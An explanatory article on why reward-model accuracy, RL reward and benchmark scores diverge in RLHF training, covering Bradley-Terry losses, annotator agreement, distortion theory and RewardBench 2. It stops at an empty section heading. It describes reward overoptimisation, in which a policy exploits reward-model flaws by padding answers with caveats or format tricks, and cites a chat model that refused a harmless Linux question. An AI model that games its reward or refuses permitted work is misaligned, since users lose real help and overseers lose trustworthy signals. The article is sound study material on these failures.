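# Why reward-model accuracy, reinforcement-learning reward and benchmark scores come apart when chat models are trained

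## How chat models are trained from preferences, and the objective mismatch claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made widely known, trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a second model on those comparisons to score new answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually apply RLHF late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions.

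Engineers measure the scoring model, called the reward model, by its accuracy; the reinforcement-learning run by its average reward; and the finished chat model by its benchmark scores. They often take a gain in one of these as a sign that the next will rise too. Objective mismatch occurs when they optimise a different quantity at each stage and wrongly assume that the quantities move together. The term comes from research on simulated control tasks, and *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applied it to chat models.

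### From two answers to a benchmark score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, an answer that an annotator chose and an answer that the annotator rejected. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. The prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One answer names Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically physics. The annotator picks the Rayleigh answer.

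Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude models, which had no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response, and a five-point scale that allowed a tie. Almost every team then reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin term to the training loss to keep some of that information. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing gains.

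A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number at the last token of an answer. To train that number on comparisons, engineers need a rule that turns two scores into a probability of winning. Most use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a positive strength and sets its chance of beating a rival to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value:

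$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training looks for the reward model that makes the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs, in the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give:

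$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. The size of the correction is one minus the probability, so training makes large corrections for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and very small ones for pairs that it already separates by a wide margin. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to the sky prompt would not change it.

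Engineers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs held back from training where the model scores the preferred answer higher. The sky pair counts as one correct ranking whether the preferred answer scores higher by 1.5 or by 0.01.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the language model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's worked examples, four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the answer with 0.7. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires computing N answers for each prompt. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Lambert's example has five prompts with four answers each. Picking the best answer to each prompt keeps every prompt in the data, but picking the best five of all twenty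 answers includes two answers to one prompt and none to another, which he says can bias the data towards easy prompts. Picking across prompts is also risky because the Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so nothing in training makes a 0.7 on one prompt comparable with a 0.7 on another.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A policy-gradient method samples answers, scores them, and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

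$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, for instance the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. For the four scores above the mean is 0.425. The answers that scored 0.7 and 0.5 lie above it and become more probable, and the other two become less probable. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and limit the size of a step. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a further network to estimate the baseline, while RLOO and GRPO take it from the other answers to the same prompt.

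Left alone, this procedure would move towards whatever answer the reward model scores highest, however odd. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If training has made an answer four times as probable as it was at the start, that difference is 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty reduces the answer's reward by 0.14. The objective has an exact solution, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Small differences in reward can therefore become large differences in behaviour. If two answers began equally probable and score 0.7 and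 0.5, the first would end up about seven times as probable as the second at $\beta = 0.1$.

During this stage, engineers watch the average reward, usually alongside the KL divergence. Unlike a conventional reinforcement-learning agent, which takes many actions and gets feedback from its environment after each one, the chat model takes a single action, its whole answer, and receives one score from a model that the engineers trained themselves.

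Finally, engineers freeze the policy and test it on benchmark questions that have nothing to do with the sky. MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GSM8K tests multi-step arithmetic reasoning through grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer. Both benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers. These are downstream scores, meaning results on an evaluation that was not the training reward, and neither formula above contains a term for them.

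### What has to hold for the scores to move together

Training on preference pairs assumes that the labels record what users want. The theoretical justification for reducing those wants to one number is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures. In Lambert's view, essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular when the options are complex. In one of his examples, an annotator compares the answer "Paris." with a longer one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. If the people who ask this question want one word, a reward model fitted to such labels will favour padding. Its accuracy on held-out pairs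 will still look excellent, because those pairs come from the same annotators. Later training metrics wouldn't reveal the error either, because the reward comes from the same source.

Accuracy on held-out pairs must also carry over to the answers that the policy will produce. The held-out answers are fixed and often come from other language models, while the policy's answers change as it learns. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, has 1,865 prompts with answers written by people or by one of 20 models, and in most of its categories the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues found that a high score on it does not guarantee a good chat model after RLHF. When the reward model and the policy descended from different base models, the resulting chat model could perform significantly worse. An engineer who picks the top reward model on the leaderboard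 can't tell from its score whether it will be accurate on the policy's answers.

During training, engineers take a higher reward to mean better answers. Lambert and Calandra describe how a reward model can score phrases too highly when they don't help the user, such as safety warnings. Optimisation then makes those phrases more common, so the reward rises while the answers fill with caveats. Later sections call the extreme form of this overoptimisation. Lambert and Calandra's examples of unwanted behaviour include a response from Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because it treated stopping a program as killing a living thing. They do not trace that refusal to a particular reward score, so the example does not establish its cause.

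Better answers may not raise benchmark scores. If a policy learns to explain a word problem patiently and end with a friendly sentence, a scoring program that expects only a number in a fixed place may mark a correct answer wrong. The resulting drop in the GSM8K score then looks like a loss of mathematical ability. A model can also gain points by learning where to put its final number, without solving any new problems. Malik and colleagues checked every item in their maths category by hand because automatic extraction of answers is brittle. Lambert and Calandra add that chat models of 2023 still needed instructions such as "thinking step by step" to reach their best results, so their benchmark scores depended partly on how the evaluator worded the prompt.

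### Objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning

The idea that a component can improve by its own measure without improving the whole system has a longer history in robotics-style control, where researchers have tested it directly. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then uses it to choose actions. Model-free methods learn from experience without such a model. A dynamics model can save real-world trials because the agent can try out actions in its predictions instead.

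Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the dynamics model and the controller optimise different objectives. The dynamics model is trained to maximise the likelihood of observed transitions, $\sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$, one step at a time, while the controller picks actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a horizon. The model's training objective includes nothing about the task, but practitioners had assumed that a more accurate model would give better control.

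There is theory behind that assumption. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of what the field calls the simulation lemma:

$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

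The left side is the error in judging a policy $\pi$ by its return in the learned model $\hat M$ instead of the real environment $M$. On the right, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's prediction error on the states and actions of the policy that gathered the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ departs from that policy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. A more accurate model tightens the bound, but only by reducing the first term. The second term grows as the policy moves away from the old data, which it must do to improve much.

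The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prediction error of 0.01, the first term alone is about 1,400 times $R_{\max}$, although no two returns in such a problem can differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. A team could cut its prediction error by a large factor and still have no guarantee about control.

The experiments of Lambert and colleagues used two standard simulated tasks: cartpole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and half cheetah, in which it makes a two-legged body run. They took 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, all from a planning algorithm called PETS, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward that a controller earned by using it, averaged over ten trials. They measured likelihood on three kinds of data. If accuracy decided performance, the two quantities would correlate perfectly. The correlations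 that *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* reports are much weaker:

| Data on which likelihood was measured | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Data gathered by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread across the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In cartpole, the relationship is fairly good on expert data but disappears when the test data cover the whole space, most of which a competent controller never visits. Half cheetah does not show the same pattern, and the paper links the odd result on its expert data to early trials that failed beyond recovery. So the usefulness of an accuracy figure depended heavily on which test data the researchers used.

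Another test re-ran the controller after each pass over the data used to train cartpole models. Reward peaked at a very different point from the lowest validation error. The better models reached high reward and then lost some of it, while their validation error was still falling slowly at pass 500. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation error would therefore have given a worse controller than the one at peak reward.

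The clearest result came from a deliberate attack on a cartpole model with a reward of 176 and a log-likelihood of 4.827. The researchers searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They found a version with a slightly better likelihood and a reward of 98. The actions planned with the two models looked similar except around one moment, when a small change in the prediction changed what the controller did. The attack shows that a model can lose almost half its reward without becoming less accurate. Because the researchers searched for such a model, we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces one. The correlations give some evidence of that, but they come from one algorithm on two simple tasks.

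Lambert and colleagues begin their explanation with classical system identification, the engineering practice from which these methods descend. It assumes nearly unlimited data covering every situation, so an accurate model is accurate wherever a controller might need it. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, gathers little data, and most of it lies along the path to its goal. A model with limited capacity then uses some of that capacity on transitions that do not matter, or is inaccurate in the states the controller is about to reach.

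To reduce the mismatch, they weighted the training loss so that transitions near the best known trajectory counted most. On cartpole, this helped when data were scarce but gave more variable results when data were plentiful. It also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which, as the paper acknowledges, defeats the purpose in any real problem. Wei and colleagues later found 46 papers that propose solutions and sorted them into four families: correcting for differences between the training data and the data the policy encounters, deriving both objectives from one probabilistic inference problem, requiring only that the model predict values correctly, and making the planner differentiable so that task performance can train the model directly. One proposed solution, in *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021), trains the model and policy on a single lower bound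 on expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic.

One-step prediction itself may not be to blame for the mismatch. Wei and colleagues note that, from a Bayesian standpoint, learning from single transitions is theoretically optimal, because those transitions contain all the information that both the model and the policy need. But the optimal policy must then take full account of its uncertainty about the model, which is generally intractable. On this view the mismatch results from approximation, and a better treatment of uncertainty could shrink it without changing the training objective. The problem remains open. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats it as tolerable while an agent has a single task in a stable world,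 where overfitting to familiar states does little harm, and as critical once the environment changes.

### The alignment ceiling

RLHF has the same structure as this problem, but with the known and unknown parts swapped. In control, the reward is given and the agent must learn how the world responds. A chat model has no such world to learn because its action is the text it writes, so engineers must learn the reward instead. Lambert and Calandra think this makes matters worse, because many remedies from control check the learned component against a true reward from the environment, which RLHF lacks. Its preference data also come from a closed set of comparisons that does not represent the people who will use the model.

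Their paper is a position paper that sets out where the pipeline makes assumptions and which of them deserve study. It contains no experiments or measurements of its own, and its picture of a reward curve diverging from an evaluation curve is an illustration, not a plot of data. Its formula for the reward-model loss also has the two scores swapped, so minimising it as printed would teach the model to rank the rejected answer higher.

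They name three broad causes of the mismatch. Engineers commonly assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. The available evaluations cover only part of what people use chat models for. Engineers also assume that a reward model trained to classify preferences is a suitable target for optimisation. These causes lead to the belief that downstream evaluations will correlate with the current policy's reward, which the researchers say nobody has proven.

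RLHF has three components that can be mismatched (the reward model, the policy and the evaluations), while the control problem had two, a dynamics model and a policy. Each pair of RLHF components forms a link. For the link between reward model and policy, training must transfer the reward model's information to the policy without also exploiting the reward model's errors. Lambert and Calandra consider this the most engineering-heavy link and the one where progress is most likely. They warn against judging a reward model by how easily a policy earns high reward from it. Teams that train large models use extra computation to look for "stable" runs in which the reward keeps rising, and selecting for a rising reward makes it more likely that the reward no longer reflects quality.

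The link between the reward model and evaluations depends on whether the signal in the preference data matches the intended use of the finished model. Engineers train reward models to agree with held-out labels, and the best accuracy they reach in practice is often only 60 to 75%. The paper expresses doubt that 100% is attainable and calls for research into what accounts for the gap, which the next section discusses. Lambert has since called reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because accuracy stands in for the usefulness of the reward, which itself stands in for the quality of the policy.

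Most people would look first at the link between policy and evaluations, because a team can plot reward and benchmark scores over the same training run and see whether they diverge. Lambert and Calandra hold that this link contributes least to the mismatch but shows it most easily. This ranking is a judgement without data behind it, and it fits a little awkwardly with their own definition, which locates the mismatch in the assumed correlation between reward and downstream evaluation. The ranking and the definition are consistent if the gap becomes visible at the end of the pipeline but originates earlier, in the reward model or the labels. That is plausible, and it would mean that tuning the optimiser to protect a benchmark score leaves the cause in place.

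The paper accepts that language models have always had a similar mismatch, since pretraining optimises next-token prediction while almost every evaluation judges a whole answer. A sceptic might reply that they have done well in spite of it. The paper's answer is that researchers do not treat next-token loss as a direct measure of how good a chat model is, but they do treat reward that way in reinforcement learning. On this account, the damage comes from the interpretation as much as from the mismatch itself, and a team that treated reward as a rough diagnostic would be at less risk.

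Lambert and Calandra recommend that researchers keep part of the system fixed while studying the rest. For example, someone who wants a reward that supports stable training should fix the evaluations beforehand, because components tuned against one another soon become correlated for reasons unrelated to quality. They also call for testing reward models for consistency, resistance to adversarial inputs and calibration on unfamiliar data, as well as agreement with labels. In their view, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, removes one interface between components but leaves the problems of data and evaluation. Retraining the reward model on feedback from a deployed chat model can correct some faults as they appear, but it adds a second feedback loop around the first.

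The paper ends by conceding that the word "mismatch" suggests there is a correct objective from which the training objectives differ, although no formal objective exists for human preferences. It acknowledges that this absence may itself cause the mismatches it describes. It also grants that the existing objective, whatever its faults, has worked well enough to produce ChatGPT.

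## What reward-model accuracy measures, and what limits it

Lambert and Calandra noted that reward models often agree with only 60 to 75% of held-out labels at best. The reward model may rank answers badly, the annotators may have made mistakes, or they may have wanted different things. You can't tell which from the percentage alone, and a bias shared by all the annotators may not lower it at all.

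### How teams collect preference labels

For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking produces comparisons quickly, because four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. But pairs from the same ranking are closely related, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together in training solved the problem.

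The contractors mostly judged prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what those people wanted. They also put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model that predicted every training label correctly could still have disagreed with the evaluators.

Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, largely by their own understanding of those words. In separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful answer. Anthropic selected workers mainly for the quality of their dialogues and did not filter them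 by how often they agreed with others. It discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, which probably removed many of the hardest pairs.

Few companies publish both their preference data and how they collected it. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best open examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, in which each pair received three to five independent judgements from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators. Labelling science questions required a relevant degree, and labelling code required experience as a software engineer. Annotators chose from six options, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models.

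Language models can also do the labelling, as GPT-4 did for the datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4's accuracy then limits the quality of the data, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. Some pairs need no judge. In one of Lambert's examples, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write in lowercase and once without. The lowercase answer becomes the chosen one, and a simple program can check that it followed the instruction.

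### How often annotators agree

Ouyang et al. and Bai et al. measured how often two people pick the same answer. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, adds a figure from four annotators per item, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. The last row of the table uses a different measure, which is not a percentage.

| People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT annotators who produced training data | 72.6% |
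| InstructGPT annotators who produced none | 77.3% |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| HREF annotators, each compared with the others | 67.0% |
| HelpSteer3 annotators, after filtering | weighted kappa of 0.890 |

The HREF figure is an average over 11 kinds of task, on which agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspect that these were unusually hard, because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

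Weighted kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. HelpSteer3 uses a version that penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. If one annotator finds the first answer slightly better and another finds the second slightly better, the penalty is small, even though they prefer different answers.

Filtering also raises the measured agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five annotators rate a pair −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, where a negative number favours the first answer. The procedure keeps the first three ratings, averages them and rounds the result to −2. The published label is "Response 1 is better", and the ratings behind it agree almost perfectly, even though two of the five people preferred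 the other answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the same kind of filtering raised kappa to 0.843 in the previous dataset, and that removing pairs with an overall rating of zero then raised it to 0.878. Filtering may well give a cleaner training signal, but the resulting kappa doesn't measure how often people disagree about chat answers in general.

These agreement rates help explain the range that Lambert and Calandra took from the OpenAI and Anthropic papers. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the fifth group and 72.4% on annotators whose labels the model had trained on, both within the range. Bai and colleagues show accuracy as curves that rise roughly with the logarithm of model size and dataset size, so the Anthropic part of the range relies on reading a chart.

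More recent scores can be higher. The best reward models trained on HelpSteer3 reach 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. These benchmarks use different questions and labels, so higher scores don't show that reward models now predict ordinary annotators' choices better.

### What random label errors do to the score

Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, that the reward model finds it with probability $a$, and that each label is wrong with probability $e$, regardless of the pair. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

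$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $e = 0.25$, measured accuracy is 0.70. A perfect reward model would score only 0.75 on the same labels. Label errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A second model with a true accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.65, so a true gap of ten points would appear as five.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of $e$. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, they agree with probability $A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, so $1-2e = \sqrt{2A-1}$. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% and a ceiling of about 84% on measured accuracy. On the same assumptions, the reward model's measured accuracy of 72.4% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%, which made it about as reliable as one annotator. A perfect model would have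 scored about 11 points higher, so a reward model can still have room to improve when it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers implies an error rate of about 25% and a ceiling near 75%, if both groups were equally prone to error.

Reward models are more likely to make errors when two answers are close in quality. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they restricted the test to pairs in which both answers scored highly. Possible explanations include the small gaps between good answers and the shortage of such answers in the training data. A reward model's average accuracy can therefore be much higher than its accuracy on the answers that a well-trained policy produces.

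Random errors harm training less than one might expect from these figures. If 95% of careful annotators would prefer the Rayleigh answer about the blue sky, and a quarter of all labels are then flipped, the share of labels favoring that answer falls to 72.5%. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.9 to about 1.0, but the better answer still scores higher. With enough data, the reward model can learn the right order from noisy labels and still have mediocre accuracy on a test with equally noisy labels.

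### When annotators want different things

Real disagreement lowers accuracy in a similar way, but collecting more labels does not remove it. Suppose 60% of users want a one-word answer to "What is the capital of France?", 40% want a sentence with some background, and nobody mislabels a pair. A reward model with no information about the user can do no better than rank the short answer higher, which gives it 60% accuracy. A hundred careful annotators per pair would give the same 60/40 split.

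Under the Bradley-Terry model, that split corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, reinforcement learning would make the short answer about 58 times as probable as the long one, if the two began equally probable. The chat model would then almost always give the short answer, although only a modest majority of annotators preferred it, and users who wanted background would rarely get it.

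The majority's choice may not even be best on average. Suppose the short answer is worth 1 to the first group and the long one 0.8, since these users don't mind a little extra text, while the second group values the short answer at 0 and the long one at 1. The average value is 0.60 for the short answer and 0.88 for the long one. Which answer the reward model scores higher depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model and picks the answer they value more with probability $\sigma(s \cdot \text{difference in value})$. (The literature usually writes $\beta$ for $s$, the same letter as the KL coefficient.) At $s = 5$, members of the first group often pick the long answer because the difference is small to them. The short answer wins only 44% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores the long one higher. At $s = 20$, the first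 group almost always picks the short answer, which now wins 59% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher even though it is worse on average. The labels are more consistent, but they no longer reflect how much more the second group cares about the difference.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large this loss can be. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. A training method's distortion is the average utility of the best policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. In the example with $s = 20$, choosing the short answer gives a ratio of 0.88/0.60, or about 1.5.

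Some loss is unavoidable. When each user supplies one comparison and utilities lie between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 at $s = 1$ and 2.53 at $s = 5$. It increases because the sigmoid function is curved. If the probability of a vote were linear in utility, counting votes would reveal average utility exactly. The sigmoid is nearly straight when $s$ is small, but it flattens out when $s$ is large, so strong and mild preferences produce almost the same votes.

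RLHF does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about $s$, which is twice the minimum for large $s$, and at most of order $s^2$. With a constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially in $s$, and no function of $s$ bounds it if the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons, has a distortion of about $s/2$ in all these settings.

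The exponential result depends on which answers the annotators compared. When users' preferences differ, no single reward fits all their choices, and the best compromise varies with the comparisons collected. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with clipped rewards and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the preference data and the starting policy in the KL term. In a representative case, the distortion grows in proportion to $s$ times a bound on the log ratio between the two distributions, apart from logarithmic factors. When the distributions are the same, the distortion is of order $s$, which is optimal up to a constant. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

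This favours collecting comparisons on the model's own answers. InstructGPT came close, since most of its comparisons used answers from the supervised models that preceded reinforcement learning. Training a new chat model on HelpSteer3, whose answers come from 17 other models, probably creates a larger mismatch between the compared answers and the model's own. The theory can't be used to estimate the effect of this mismatch in practice, because it treats one prompt at a time and describes worst cases.

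A policy that uses information about the user can avoid part of the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe two equally common types of user, each of whom values one answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average of 0.5, while one that distinguishes the two types achieves 1. They also tested a method that learns from one comparison per user but conditions its answers on group membership. On human ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both are mild compared with the theoretical extremes. Anyone using the method needs to know in advance which groups matter and who belongs to them.

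### Biases that annotators share

The label problems described so far reduce measured accuracy, but a habit shared by all the annotators can raise it by making their labels easier to predict. For example, they may all prefer a polished answer to a correct but hesitantly worded one.

Anthropic's crowdworkers gave some evidence of this. Bai and colleagues told them in the instructions that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which the workers could have discovered by clicking them.

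The reward models trained on these labels made related mistakes. Anthropic tested them on a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where their accuracy was 86%, above a reported human average of 75%. In their three most confident errors, they scored a more sophisticated but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. The worst error was on a prompt asking how US presidential elections work. A fluent explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, scored far higher than an answer that apologised for not knowing.

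The annotators may not be to blame for that error. Anthropic researchers wrote the misleading answer themselves, and the reward models had trained only on text from language models, so the unfamiliar writing may have contributed. The observation about dead links concerns the crowdworkers directly, but it is informal. Together, the error and the observation make it plausible that there is a preference for polish over accuracy, but they don't show how common it is.

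Annotators' working practices can also affect labels. In HelpSteer3, annotators managed by one vendor mostly gave clear verdicts, while those managed by the vendor for the multilingual data gave many ratings near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the answers closer in quality. A reward model trained on both sets may learn the vendors' rating habits along with users' preferences.

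### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Researchers use public benchmarks because accuracy on one team's held-out labels is hard to compare with accuracy on another's. RewardBench, released in 2024, became the most widely used. Each item pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%.

By 2025 the best models exceeded 95% on the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues no longer considered it useful for comparing strong reward models. They also pointed out features that let a model score well for the wrong reasons. In the maths questions, the chosen answers put their result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "Answer", so a model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. For some of the harder chat questions, GPT-4 decided which answer was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

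RewardBench 2 tries to avoid judgements of taste by defining a correct answer wherever possible. Malik and colleagues built six domains, each with its own way of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The last column shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in their paper.

| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark separates right from wrong | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
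| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree on whether the answer is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics for when to comply or refuse, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
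| Ties | 102 | Several answers are correct and the rest are wrong | 81.2 |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The top model scores 84.1 overall, but a team that cares mainly about exact instructions would learn more from its score of 66.3 in that domain. Most of the leading models in the paper score below 50 there.

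Outside Ties, each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop may come from the format rather than from harder questions. A model that wins 90% of comparisons against a single wrong answer would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. They usually aren't, because all three comparisons involve the same correct answer, so the real effect is probably smaller.

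The Ties domain tests the size of the score differences as well as their order. "Red" and "green" are both correct answers when a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow, so a good reward model should give them similar scores. The domain's score combines two checks. Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scores the correct answers 3.0, 2.7 and 2.6 and the best wrong answer 1.5 passes both. If it instead scores "red" 6.0, in place of the 3.0, the ranking is still right but it fails the second check. During reinforcement learning, such a reward would push the policy towards always saying "red" more strongly than away from wrong answers.

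About 70% of the prompts come from real, previously unpublished conversations. Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the tests used to evaluate finished chat models, which makes it harder to tell whether reward-model accuracy predicts downstream scores.

Suppose a reward-model benchmark reuses questions from GSM8K, and some reward models were trained on those questions and their answers. These models will tend to score correct answers highly, which will raise both their benchmark accuracy and the downstream score when they are used for best-of-N sampling on GSM8K. Reward models without that exposure will do worse on both. Across the group, accuracy and downstream performance will appear closely related, even if neither predicts performance on new maths problems.

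Malik and colleagues therefore compared their prompts with twenty common downstream evaluations and found no overlap, before running the best-of-N and PPO experiments described in the next section. Scores on the old and new benchmarks also correlated less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained. They take this as a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

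## How well reward-model accuracy predicts the trained model

RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical eight-billion-parameter reward model. Finding out how useful that reward model is takes far longer, because it requires training a chat model against it and then evaluating the chat model. To see whether the benchmark score can replace this longer test, researchers have trained the same chat model against several reward models and compared each one's accuracy with the quality of the resulting chat model. Each comparison requires a separate training run, so most of these studies include fewer than twenty reward models.

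### What a correlation over a few reward models can show

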